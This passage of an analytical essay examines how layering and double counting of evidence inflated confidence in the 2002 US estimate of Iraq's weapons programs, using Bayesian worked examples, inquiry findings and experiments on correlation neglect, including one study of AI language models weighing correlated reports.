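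The agencies recorded their disagreement about the tubes in the estimate, so a careful reader could have found it. But someone who read only that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its program would have assumed that the Energy Department's vote strengthened the CIA's case. In fact, the department thought the CIA was wrong about the tubes, which were the CIA's most important evidence.

### How the rocket became a cover story

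Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. NGIC called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was using the story because it knew its nuclear plans had been discovered. The CIA told senior officials much the same. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove among some analysts, because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support.

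Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets deserved little weight in either direction. Iraq would have said this if it was true, and probably also if it was building centrifuges. The statement would support the centrifuge theory only if Iraq was more likely to mention rockets when lying than when telling the truth, and nobody gave a reason to think so.

Iraq's secrecy was also consistent with buying the tubes for rockets, because UN sanctions prohibited it from importing them for any military purpose and it would have had to hide the purchase either way. The estimate's drafters noted that Iraq was buying the tubes through intermediaries in other countries, but CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade told the Committee that it used front companies even for everyday goods it could have bought openly.

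The match with the 1996 rocket was different because analysts could check it without trusting what Iraq was now saying. Suppose an analyst thought there was an 80 percent chance that the tubes were for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. Tubes for the Nasser 81 would certainly have the rocket's dimensions. Suppose also that centrifuge tubes had a 10 percent chance of having those dimensions, a generous estimate, either by coincidence or because Iraq wanted to disguise them. The match is then ten times as likely if the tubes are for rockets, so the odds of centrifuges fall to 4 to 10, or a probability of 29 percent. An analyst could therefore take Iraqi deception seriously and still learn something from the match. The probability would have stayed at 80 percent only if the analyst had been certain that Iraq would build its centrifuges from rocket-sized tubes.

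Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, later told the Iraq Survey Group that the rocket would have made a poor cover story because Iraq had difficulty importing any goods. He had an interest in denying a secret program, but the sanctions support his point.

### Which sources the agencies believed

The premise also influenced what evidence was collected. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that none of the instructions to the officers who recruited informants told them to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons. The instructions were based on the assumption that it did, and told officers to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making.

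Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Analysts and collectors generally assumed these informants were lying or ignorant, and that those who reported weapons were well informed. One source told the Americans that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because in the Middle East that would be "tantamount to suicide". According to the WMD Commission, this source may have come closer to the truth than any other. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had bluffed about having them because he feared his neighbors, above all Iran.

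An Iraqi official's denial was weak evidence, since the official might well deny a secret program that existed. But people who reported weapons could also have reasons to lie, such as asylum or money. Because the agencies doubted only the denials, agreement among the remaining sources meant almost nothing. Suppose five of ten informants report weapons and five deny them. If an officer discards the denials, the five remaining sources all agree. If nine had denied the weapons, the officer would be left with one report and nothing to contradict it.

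The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Commission that they could have concluded Iraq was not rebuilding its program only if a very well-placed and reliable human source had given them specific information. But collectors were inclined to regard anyone who said this as a source of disinformation, so they were unlikely to pursue the evidence the analysts needed.

Analysts treated physical searches similarly. They had identified a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a place where Iraq could make biological agents. UN inspectors went there after returning to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of weapons work. That result should have lowered the estimated probability of weapons work there at least a little, even though inspections can miss things, particularly if the hosts are good at hiding them. According to the Committee, many analysts instead attributed such findings to the inspectors' inexperience.

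### From biological weapons to chemical weapons and drones

Because the premise covered all of Iraq's weapons, analysts could carry confidence from one kind of weapon to another. Some chemical weapons specialists doubted at times that Iraq had a large stockpile. Curveball's reports of biological weapons laboratories on trailers then pushed them "in the other direction". A CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

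Such an inference can be sound. A government that hides one banned program is more likely to be hiding another. But the second judgment then has to fall when the first one does. Suppose an analyst thinks that Iraq has a chemical program with a probability of 80 percent if it has a hidden biological one, and 40 percent if it doesn't. If the analyst is 90 percent sure of the biological program, the chemical probability is

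(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.76

If Curveball's collapse cuts confidence in the biological program to 30 percent, the chemical probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52

The evidence about chemical weapons, such as the tanker trucks, has not changed. But an analyst who had forgotten where the extra confidence came from would have stayed at 76 percent.

The judgment about Iraq's drones depended even more directly on the judgment that it had biological weapons, since Iraq could hardly have built aircraft to spread an agent it did not have. Most agencies thought its small drones were "probably" for biological attacks, largely because of its earlier programs. Before 1991 Iraq had begun converting a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft for spraying biological agents. It later tried to convert a training jet, the L-29, which analysts saw as the MiG's successor. When that program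 faltered after a crash in 2000, they inferred that the small drones had taken over its mission. The Commission found only one human source who reported that the small drones were for chemical or biological weapons. Other intelligence showed that Iraq was buying equipment suited to reconnaissance.

An Iraqi purchasing agent working abroad had ordered autopilots and gyroscopes for the drones, along with mapping software that covered only the United States. In the October estimate, the agencies wrote that this "strongly" suggested Iraq was investigating drone attacks on American territory.

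The agent said he had ordered the software by mistake. He said it was cheap and he had worried that the other parts might not work without it. He refused to submit to a thorough examination by the foreign intelligence service that questioned him. A CIA analyst who interviewed him while the estimate was being drafted at first thought he was lying, because the distributor's website did not offer the software on the same page as the autopilots. The analyst then found that the site had changed since early 2001, when the agent used it, and that it had offered the software then just as he described.

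This was a good check, because a false story would probably have failed it. Several CIA analysts wanted to soften the wording, but Tenet heard of their concerns only after the agency heads had met. He left "strongly" in because the new information was unconfirmed and the other agencies had already approved the text. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA did not share the additional information with the other agencies until well after the estimate was published. On October 7, Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq was exploring ways to use the drones against the United States.

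The agencies weakened their claim over the following months. In an estimate published in January 2003, they wrote only that the software could support such an attack. The Air Force, the DIA and the Army added that Iraq may simply have wanted maps. By early March the CIA was telling Congress that the purchase might have been inadvertent. Iraqi officials later told the Iraq Survey Group that the software had come in a package with the autopilots.

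Analysts still believed that the drones were for biological weapons. In one memorandum, the agencies warned senior officials that Iraq would probably claim they were for reconnaissance or target practice. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the more advanced model was indeed for reconnaissance.

The missile judgments show how much the premise mattered. Technical intelligence gathered from outside Iraq could show that a missile flew farther than the 150-kilometer limit, whatever analysts thought of Saddam's intentions, and the agencies were right that Iraq had broken that limit. They were wrong that it had also kept a few dozen Scuds, a conclusion they drew from gaps in its records by assuming that the missing missiles were hidden.

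### Three judgments that could fail together

Even a skeptical reader of the October 2002 estimate might have thought the agencies were unlikely to be wrong about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons all at once.

Suppose each judgment has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If three judgments each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 2.7 percent. The reader can then be more than 97 percent sure that at least one is right. But if a single premise makes all three right or wrong together, the chance that all three are wrong is 30 percent, and the reader can be only 70 percent sure that Iraq has any of the three programs.

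The Iraq judgments were somewhere in between, because each also had weaknesses of its own. Curveball could have been lying about trailers even if Iraq had been making germ weapons in a basement. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the premise is false, in which case all three judgments are wrong. If the premise is true, suppose each judgment has a separate 12.5 percent chance of being wrong. Each is then still wrong 30 percent of the time overall, since 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125) = 0.3. The chance that all three are wrong is

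0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125³) = about 0.202

| | Independent | Partly dependent | One premise decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong judgments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All three right | 34 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |
| All three wrong | 2.7 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| A second is wrong, once the first is known to be | 30 percent | 71 percent | 100 percent |

A shared premise makes the judgments more likely to be all right or all wrong, without making them less accurate on average. That matters a great deal to someone who would go to war over any one of them. An error in one judgment is also a reason to doubt the others. If the judgments were independent, learning that the nuclear one was wrong would not change the chance that either of the other two was wrong. In the partly dependent case, it should raise the chance that the chemical judgment is wrong from 30 percent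 to 71 percent.

The agencies had a chance to notice such a warning before the invasion. In early 2003 IAEA inspectors investigated the tubes in Iraq. They found a working rocket factory with 13,000 finished rockets, all made from the old tubes. Many of the remaining old tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted new ones with a protective coating. The inspectors also traced the strict tolerances through Iraqi paperwork, matching each design change to a new request to suppliers. On March 7 the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The CIA rejected the finding and suggested to senior officials that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

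## How much of the failure these errors explain

On the evidence they had in October 2002, the agencies could reasonably have written that Iraq might still have chemical and biological weapons, but they wrote that it had them. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted the weaker claim and rejected the stronger one. Layering and double counting explain much of why the agencies made the stronger claim, but much less of their underlying belief that Iraq was hiding something. They had held that belief for years, and Iraq's own behavior encouraged it.

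### What a careful estimate would have said

The Committee applied a rule often credited to Colin Powell, that analysts should separate what they know, what they don't know and what they think. Most of what the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 war. They also knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors and was trying to import dual-use goods. They did not know whether Iraq had kept any weapons, or what it wanted the goods for. They thought it had kept weapons and was making more, and the estimate presented this opinion as fact.

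The agencies had written more carefully before. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a nuclear weapon. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had begun, and according to the WMD Commission, they admitted that they could not tell whether the five to seven years had already started. In December 2001 the DIA put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 tons or less and wrote that it could not confirm any current production.

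The right-hand column below is a reconstruction, based on the Committee's conclusions and these earlier papers.

| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Wording the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons and has resumed production | Iraq may have kept old weapons and could make more; we cannot confirm that it is doing so |
| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons, and most of its program is larger than before the Gulf War | Iraq could make such weapons and is renovating old sites; mobile plants are possible, but most reports of them come from one man we have never questioned |
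| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its program | Iraq has kept its scientists and seeks equipment with possible nuclear uses; we have no firm evidence that it is rebuilding |
| Drones | Iraq's drones are probably for biological attack | The drones are more likely for reconnaissance, though biological attack is possible |

Without these errors, the conclusion about Iraq's nuclear program would probably have changed. According to the Commission, if not for the aluminum tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program. But double counting was only part of the problem with the tubes evidence. The Army's rocket analysts did not know the tolerances Iraq's rocket required, and counting their opinion once instead of three times would have reduced its influence without correcting it.

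These errors also do not fully explain why the agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had hidden up to a few dozen Scud missiles. UN inspectors could not account for two of the 819 Scuds Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union and seven similar missiles it had built, along with some warheads and fuel. But the agencies also gave the Committee more than twenty reports of hidden Scuds or related equipment, from at least ten human sources, some of them independent.

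Even honest Iraqis could have been wrong about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because they too could have believed Saddam's bluff. It convinced many of his own generals, who were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. An agency that carefully checked whether its informants had met or copied one another would not have discovered that they all believed the same bluff. It could have given more weight to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and said that Iraq had destroyed all its Scuds. The estimate did not mention his statement.

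### Starting belief, new evidence and stated confidence

An analyst's confidence in a claim should depend on how likely the claim seemed at the start and how much weight the new evidence deserves. The confidence the analyst states to readers can differ from this. Double counting gives the new evidence too much weight, while layering makes the stated confidence too high because the analyst leaves out the doubt about earlier steps.

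Suppose an analyst considers two claims about Iraq's chemical weapons. The first, that Iraq kept some old ones, seems 80 percent likely from its history. The second, that it has restarted production, seems 20 percent likely. For each claim, the analyst receives new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning the evidence is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. But the analyst mistakes this evidence for three independent items and multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, instead of 2.

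| Claim | At the start | Evidence counted once | Evidence counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq kept some old chemical weapons | 80 percent | 89 percent | 97 percent |
| Iraq has restarted production | 20 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |

The analyst would believe the first claim with or without double counting, but double counting changes the judgment on the second from "probably not" to "probably". The error therefore does the most harm when a claim seemed unlikely at the start. In 2002 those were the new claims, that Iraq was producing chemical agents again and rebuilding its nuclear program.

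If the analyst then writes that Iraq "has restarted production", readers don't see even the 33 percent chance that it has not. The next drafter may begin from that sentence and treat production as nearly certain. The October estimate built on twelve earlier papers, and the Commission found that previous assessments, based on thin reporting, had become "a relatively unquestioned baseline" through repetition. Layering made the original suspicion of Iraq harder to question, though it did not create it.

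### The case for the analysts

The Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the analysts had made errors they could have corrected. But he thought the corrections would only have made their assessments less certain, not fundamentally changed their conclusion. *Superforecasting*, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), calls this a devastating criticism because some members of Congress might have wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt before supporting an invasion. A 60 or 70 percent chance that Saddam was producing weapons of mass destruction would not have satisfied them.

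The White House might not have cared what the estimate said. According to *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

The Commission agreed with part of Jervis's argument. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons, or for failing to learn what perhaps six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated source of its own in Iraq reporting on these programs. Without one, better reasoning could hardly have shown that the weapons were gone.

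In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, for example to escape sanctions. The Commission doubted that such a paper would have led the agencies to the right answer, though it would have warned policymakers of the possibility. It would also have helped analysts weigh their evidence. To judge a likelihood ratio, they had to ask how probable the evidence would be if Iraq had no weapons. A disarmed Iraq that feared its neighbors might still have obstructed inspectors and bought goods through front companies. Analysts who never considered that possibility could easily overrate those signs as evidence of weapons.

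Jervis's conclusion therefore fits the belief that Iraq had kept some old weapons better than it fits the nuclear judgment, which needed the tubes.

Stuart Cohen, who was acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council when it published the estimate, defended it more strongly. In the CIA's *Iraq's WMD Programs* (2003), a statement issued while the search in Iraq was still going on, he wrote that no reasonable person could have studied all the information and reached "profoundly different" conclusions. He pointed out that the information ran to "literally millions of pages", and that the United Nations and many other intelligence services had reached essentially the same view. But we can't tell from the number of pages or services how many independent origins the evidence had.

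Cohen also rejected the charge that major judgments had rested on single sources. He wrote that most had several sources, and that one good source can be enough, as with Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West in the early 1960s. That is fair as a general point, but Cohen himself described Penkovsky as having direct access and a record of being right, and the agencies had established neither for Curveball.

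Cohen worried that analysts under constant attack would stop making judgments that went beyond "ironclad evidence" and would miss real threats. The agencies had already missed one such threat in Iraq.

### The underestimate before 1991

In November 1990, the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. Kenneth Pollack, who began his career as a CIA military analyst, recalled in a Brookings essay (2016) that he saw the agency's technical analysts make this mistake.

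In 1990, analysts treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no advanced program, but by 2002 many thought it showed that Iraq was good at hiding one.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq has an active program, or odds of 4 to 1, and then a search finds nothing. The search is certain to find nothing if there is no program, so how much the analyst should lower those odds depends on how often such a search would miss an active one.

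| Chance of missing an active program | Probability of a program after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 44 percent |
| 80 percent | 76 percent |
| 100 percent | 80 percent |

Analysts learned in 1991 that searches were easier to defeat than they had thought, which was a good reason to move down this table. That lesson could justify giving almost no weight to a search that found nothing, but not becoming more confident because of it.

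Cohen denied that the agencies had exaggerated to make up for their earlier mistake. He wrote that they had only warned readers that they might be underestimating Iraq again. The Committee, however, traced the agencies' bias partly to the surprise of 1991. It thought that criticism of them for failing to "connect the dots" before the September 11 attacks had probably strengthened it.

Analysts also knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and they told the Commission that this had pushed them toward a worst-case approach. That approach can make sense when deciding whether soldiers need protective suits. But the drafters did not tell readers they were using it, so readers could mistake a worst case for a best guess. By contrast, in a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that June, the CIA had called its approach "purposefully aggressive".

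### Whether political pressure changed the judgments

Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the weapons judgments. Three Democratic senators, Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin, disagreed with the Committee on this point. They argued that senior officials had announced their conclusions before the agencies wrote the estimate. On August 26, 2002, for instance, Cheney said "we know" that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons. The senators thought it was no coincidence that the errors in the estimate "all broke in one direction".

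They also cited the CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints about slanted analysis. He had told the Committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq intelligence was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. A team led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, had described "significant pressure" to find evidence linking Iraq to al-Qaeda.

Five Republican senators replied that Kerr and his colleagues had given the Committee a milder account, in which the questioning resembled that on other subjects of high interest and nobody pressed analysts to reach particular conclusions. CIA staff had also said that officials repeated their questions because the first answers were unsatisfactory.

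Errors in one direction can't settle the dispute, because we should expect them from political pressure and also from a shared premise that Iraq was hiding weapons. The analysts' denials are weak evidence too, because someone who had unconsciously adjusted a judgment to please officials would also deny it.

The timing of the judgments is more informative. The CIA reported in 1996 and 1998, under President Clinton, that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons, and it linked the tubes to uranium enrichment in April 2001, five months before the September 11 attacks. Pressure to support the invasion cannot explain either judgment, though it might help explain why the agencies sounded so much surer by October 2002.

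The analysts' work on terrorism also tests the effect of pressure, because officials pushed hard for a different answer. One Pentagon staff member wrote that the CIA's interpretation of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda "ought to be ignored", and the criticism reached the Secretary of Defense. Tenet postponed a paper on those ties so that his analysts could meet Pentagon officials who objected to it. Yet the agencies did not conclude that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a cooperative, operational relationship. This suggests that pressure could not easily reverse a judgment. But on weapons, analysts already leaned the same way as the officials, and it takes less pressure to make people surer of what they already believe.

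Jervis began his study expecting to blame political pressure. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (2010), he explained that he changed his mind because intelligence services had reached similar conclusions even in countries that opposed the war, and because the American agencies most exposed to political pressure had dissented. The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks, because allied services exchanged reports and sometimes analysis. Still, it is hard to see why White House pressure would have swayed services whose governments opposed the invasion. Fulton Armstrong, a member of the National Intelligence Council from 2000 to 2004, argued in the same magazine that the errors were not so innocent, according to Commonweal (2010).

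Analysts can also feel pressure when no one asks them for a different answer. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a post then held by Paul Pillar, described to the Commission a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly believed that war was inevitable. He did not think this climate had dictated the judgments, and he could not see how analysts would have reached different ones on chemical and biological weapons or the nuclear program. But the Commission believed some analysts had felt that challenges to the consensus would be unwelcome. Analysts at WINPAC said managers there rewarded work that fit the consensus.

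That problem extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's analytical branch, the figure was 23 percent.

The approach of war may have mattered most after the estimate was finished. In early 2003 Iraq was cooperating with UN inspectors, who were finding no weapons programs, but the agencies did not reconsider. Jervis (2017) conjectured in *The mother of all post-mortems* that this was because intelligence officers had realized by the end of 2002 that the United States would invade whatever they said, and had essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work. If he is right, policy contributed to the failure in a way that has little to do with layering or double counting.

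### If the weapons had been found

Jervis also criticized the inquiries, arguing that if Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programs, few people would have cared or even noticed that the agencies had been too certain, had not examined their assumptions and had exaggerated the reliability of their sources.

He is probably right. Presidents rarely appoint commissions to examine estimates that turned out to be correct. If American troops had found a real mobile laboratory, Curveball might have passed for an excellent source even if he had never been near it.

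But people had noticed the faults before anyone knew the outcome. Energy Department analysts objected to the CIA's view of the tubes within a day, INR voted against the nuclear judgment, and a CIA operations officer challenged the case for Curveball in December 2002. The investigators also accepted some of the reasoning that led to wrong answers. The Committee thought it reasonable to conclude that Iraq might have kept old weapons, and the Commission called the agencies' starting hypothesis "not unreasonable".

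The objection is stronger against anyone who treats the wrong answers alone as proof of bad analysis. An analyst who is 90 percent sure should still be wrong one time in ten. The three wrong judgments should not count as three separate failures, because they depended partly on the same premise and tended to fail together. The reports behind the estimate are better evidence against it, because they did not justify the confidence the agencies expressed.

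Analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. They had little information both times, and concluded first that Iraq was years from a bomb and later that it was rebuilding its program. A constant tendency to exaggerate threats could explain only the second error, but too much confidence in thin evidence can explain both.

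## What experiments show, and whether the new rules help

Volunteers in experiments make mistakes similar to those of the analysts who wrote the October 2002 estimate, even when the volunteers have plenty of time and can see where every piece of information came from. This suggests that the analysts' short deadline and secret, second-hand material don't fully explain their overconfidence. Volunteers do better when the task is simple or when someone points out the shared source, so a useful remedy would probably have to simplify the task or point out shared sources.

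### Treating the likeliest step as certain

The psychology paper *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examined a shortcut that resembles layering. In a chain of uncertain inferences, people pick the most likely answer to the first question and then reason from it as if it were certain.

Suppose an informant reports that an Iraqi factory has bought a certain chemical. The chance of such a purchase is 80 percent if the factory makes nerve agent and 10 percent if it doesn't. The informant reports a purchase 80 percent of the time when there was one and 20 percent of the time when there was none. An analyst who guesses that the purchase took place, and then forgets that this was a guess, uses a likelihood ratio of 8. Starting from even odds, that gives an 89 percent chance that the factory makes nerve agent.

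A proper calculation includes the chance that the informant is wrong. If the factory makes nerve agent, the chance of the report is

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

If it does not, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.26

The ratio is 0.68 divided by 0.26, or about 2.6, and the probability of nerve agent is 72 percent.

*A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) derives "adjusted likelihood ratios" of this kind for any number of unreliable sources reporting on the same event, whether they agree or conflict. In the factory example, two more equally reliable informants whose mistakes are independent would raise the ratio to about 7. Adding more informants could never raise it above 8, because they can only establish that the purchase happened.

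The shortcut causes little error when the first step is nearly certain. If the informant were right 99 percent of the time, the correct ratio would be about 7.4, close to the shortcut's 8. The shortcut causes a large error when the first step is only fairly likely, as with the tanker trucks.

Schum (1973) noted that real problems often involve long chains whose links depend on each other in complicated ways, so few people could do the calculation in their heads. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) addressed the problem for the US Army Research Institute 28 years before the October estimate.

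### Averaging messages that repeat one number

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice double counting when they have everything they need to correct it. Participants estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers, which were equally accurate and made unrelated errors. One group saw all four signals. The other saw the first computer's signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the others. These participants knew how the averages were calculated, so they could work out the original signals with simple arithmetic.

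Suppose the signals are 400, 100, 120 and 180. The best estimate from the signals alone is their average, 200. The second group sees 400, 250, 260 and 290, which average 300. A participant who takes that average gives the first signal five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully allowed for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who did not. In the example above, a score of 0.68 would mean an estimate of about 268. Higher stakes hardly helped, since in another session people with overlapping messages earned almost twice as much on average but still had a median score of 0.65.

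In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00, although individual scores varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants could do the calculation but approached the problem the wrong way. Directing their attention to the independent signals behind the messages changed their estimates a great deal.

That is encouraging for anyone designing a remedy, but the participants knew exactly which messages overlapped and by how much, which intelligence analysts rarely know. In 2002, for example, nobody told the CIA's analysts that the reports on Niger came from one set of papers.

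### Four articles and one expert

Most readers of intelligence judge words rather than numbers, and *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested how people judge written articles. Participants read invented articles on questions such as whether Japan's economy would improve. One group read four articles in favor, each citing a different expert, and one against. A second group read the same mix, but the four articles in favor all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100.

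Each experiment had 240 participants, divided equally among the groups. The table shows the difference between the groups, in points, for four of the five experiments.

| Subject of the articles | Four experts compared with one article per side | One repeated expert compared with one article per side | Four experts compared with one repeated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 | +13 | +2 |
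| A Swedish tax, in student essays | +12 | +11 | +1 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about sources first | +14 | +11 | +3 |
| A bear at a high school | +23 | +4 | +19 |

In the first three rows, repeating one expert was almost as persuasive as citing four. Participants could pick out the experts' names afterward, so they had not simply missed the repetition. The result was much the same among those who remembered every name correctly.

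In the remaining experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if each cited a different source or if all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16 percent preferred the single source. Even among those who chose different sources, later ratings did not differ significantly between four experts and one. This is weak evidence that they ignored their own principle, because each group had only about 40 such people and the ratings did differ by about six points in the expected direction.

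The result was different when the articles were about a bear sighting. The sources were students who said they had or had not seen the bear, and participants gave little extra weight to four articles quoting one witness. Curveball also claimed to be an eyewitness, so readers of the estimate might have discounted the repetition if they had known about it, but the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" gave them no reason to.

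Giving a repeated expert some extra weight can be reasonable. If four journalists each looked for the best economist and all chose the same one, their choice is evidence that the economist is good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment because students could not check an economist's claims, but they acknowledged that readers might still have thought the students had chosen the most persuasive source. Intelligence officers could reason the same way about a report that several foreign services had accepted, but this would be sound only if each service had checked the report and been able to reject it.

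Participants might also doubt that four economists are independent, since all four may use the same data. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a later experiment in which people read tweets about election polls. They found agreement among different pollsters more convincing than one poll repeated several times, provided they understood that the pollsters had gathered their evidence separately. The researchers repeated and extended the study with another 365 people.

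People also differ in how they respond to shared and separate sources. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) had 75 people judge 60 claims each, after reading social media posts that relied on either one source or four. Only about a third responded to the difference. Three quarters of those were more persuaded by separate sources, and the rest by a shared one. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a study of 78 American adults, also found that most people were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent.

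The number of repetitions matters too. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, people saw up to ten posts in favor of genetically modified crops, which either all cited the same expert or each cited a different one. Confidence rose in both groups over the first few posts. After that, more posts citing the same expert had no effect, while posts citing new experts continued to raise confidence. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which used posts against the crops. The experiments included 132 and 146 people after the researchers excluded those who failed memory checks, including one on whether they had seen one expert or several.

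People who know a source is repeating itself may therefore stop responding to it long before the hundredth report. Participants still gave the first few repetitions about as much weight as they gave new experts.

Dependence can also come from a shared bias, as it did with the belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people, who were less impressed by agreement among people who shared a bias. The participants could see the bias, but most analysts in 2002 shared the belief about Iraq and had little reason to see it as a bias.

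### Counting each source only once

The simplest remedy is to count each source once. That is right for exact copies, but it throws away evidence when one source has made several separate observations.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the middle ground. It applies to numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed and equally large on average. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then *k* estimates are worth

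*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. Four estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6 independent estimates. However many more arrive, the total can't exceed 1 / 0.5, or 2.

Shao and colleagues then tested the "count once" rule on four AI language models. Each problem had a yes-or-no answer and two sources that each made three reports. Every report had a 65 percent chance of being right. They varied how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source, and told the models how the reports had been produced. The exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports, was as follows.

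| Correlation between one source's reports | Value of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 problems where the correlation was zero, which made their answers less accurate. The rule hurt a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were independent and helped it when they were copies. The models may not need the rule for plain copies, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models tested already discounted exact repetitions strongly.

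An analyst who applied the rule to Curveball would have lost almost no information, because the main doubt was about his honesty and affected all his reports. The rule would have been too strict for satellite pictures of 11 different depots. The pictures came from one collection system and depended on the same interpretation of one type of truck, but each also added new information about a different place. Analysts need to ask what could make the reports wrong at the same time and judge how likely that is.

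### What the 2004 law and the directives require

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, between the two inquiries' reports, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. According to the Director's office (ODNI), the act also required the Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective, used all available sources and met proper standards of analysis. The law therefore assigned responsibility for preventing both errors, and the Director's directives contain the detailed rules.

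Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for reasoning. It was first issued in 2007, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced that version. Later amendments made the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints more independent and required agencies to train analysts in the standards every year.

Several of its rules address layering. Analysts should keep intelligence reports distinct from their own assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false. They should also tell readers how a major judgment differs from earlier ones and why. Under that rule, the October estimate would have had to explain why 100 tons of chemical agent, once the top of the range, had become the bottom.

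Analysts must also use standard terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" for 20 to 45 percent. They may not combine a confidence level, such as "high confidence", with a probability in the same sentence, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance of an event.

These terms show doubt about a single claim, but not necessarily about a chain of claims. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps, each "likely" if the ones before it hold. At the bottom of the range for "likely", the chance that all three hold is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17 percent, which is "very unlikely" in the directive's terms. At the top, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is a "roughly even chance". An analyst could use the correct term at every step and still wrongly call the conclusion "likely". The directive contains no instruction to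 combine the steps.

It is also hard to judge whether a paper meets the standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use criteria based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. One person's ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several people were good. They recommended at least three raters for each report. The study measured whether raters agreed, not whether papers that met the standards were more accurate.

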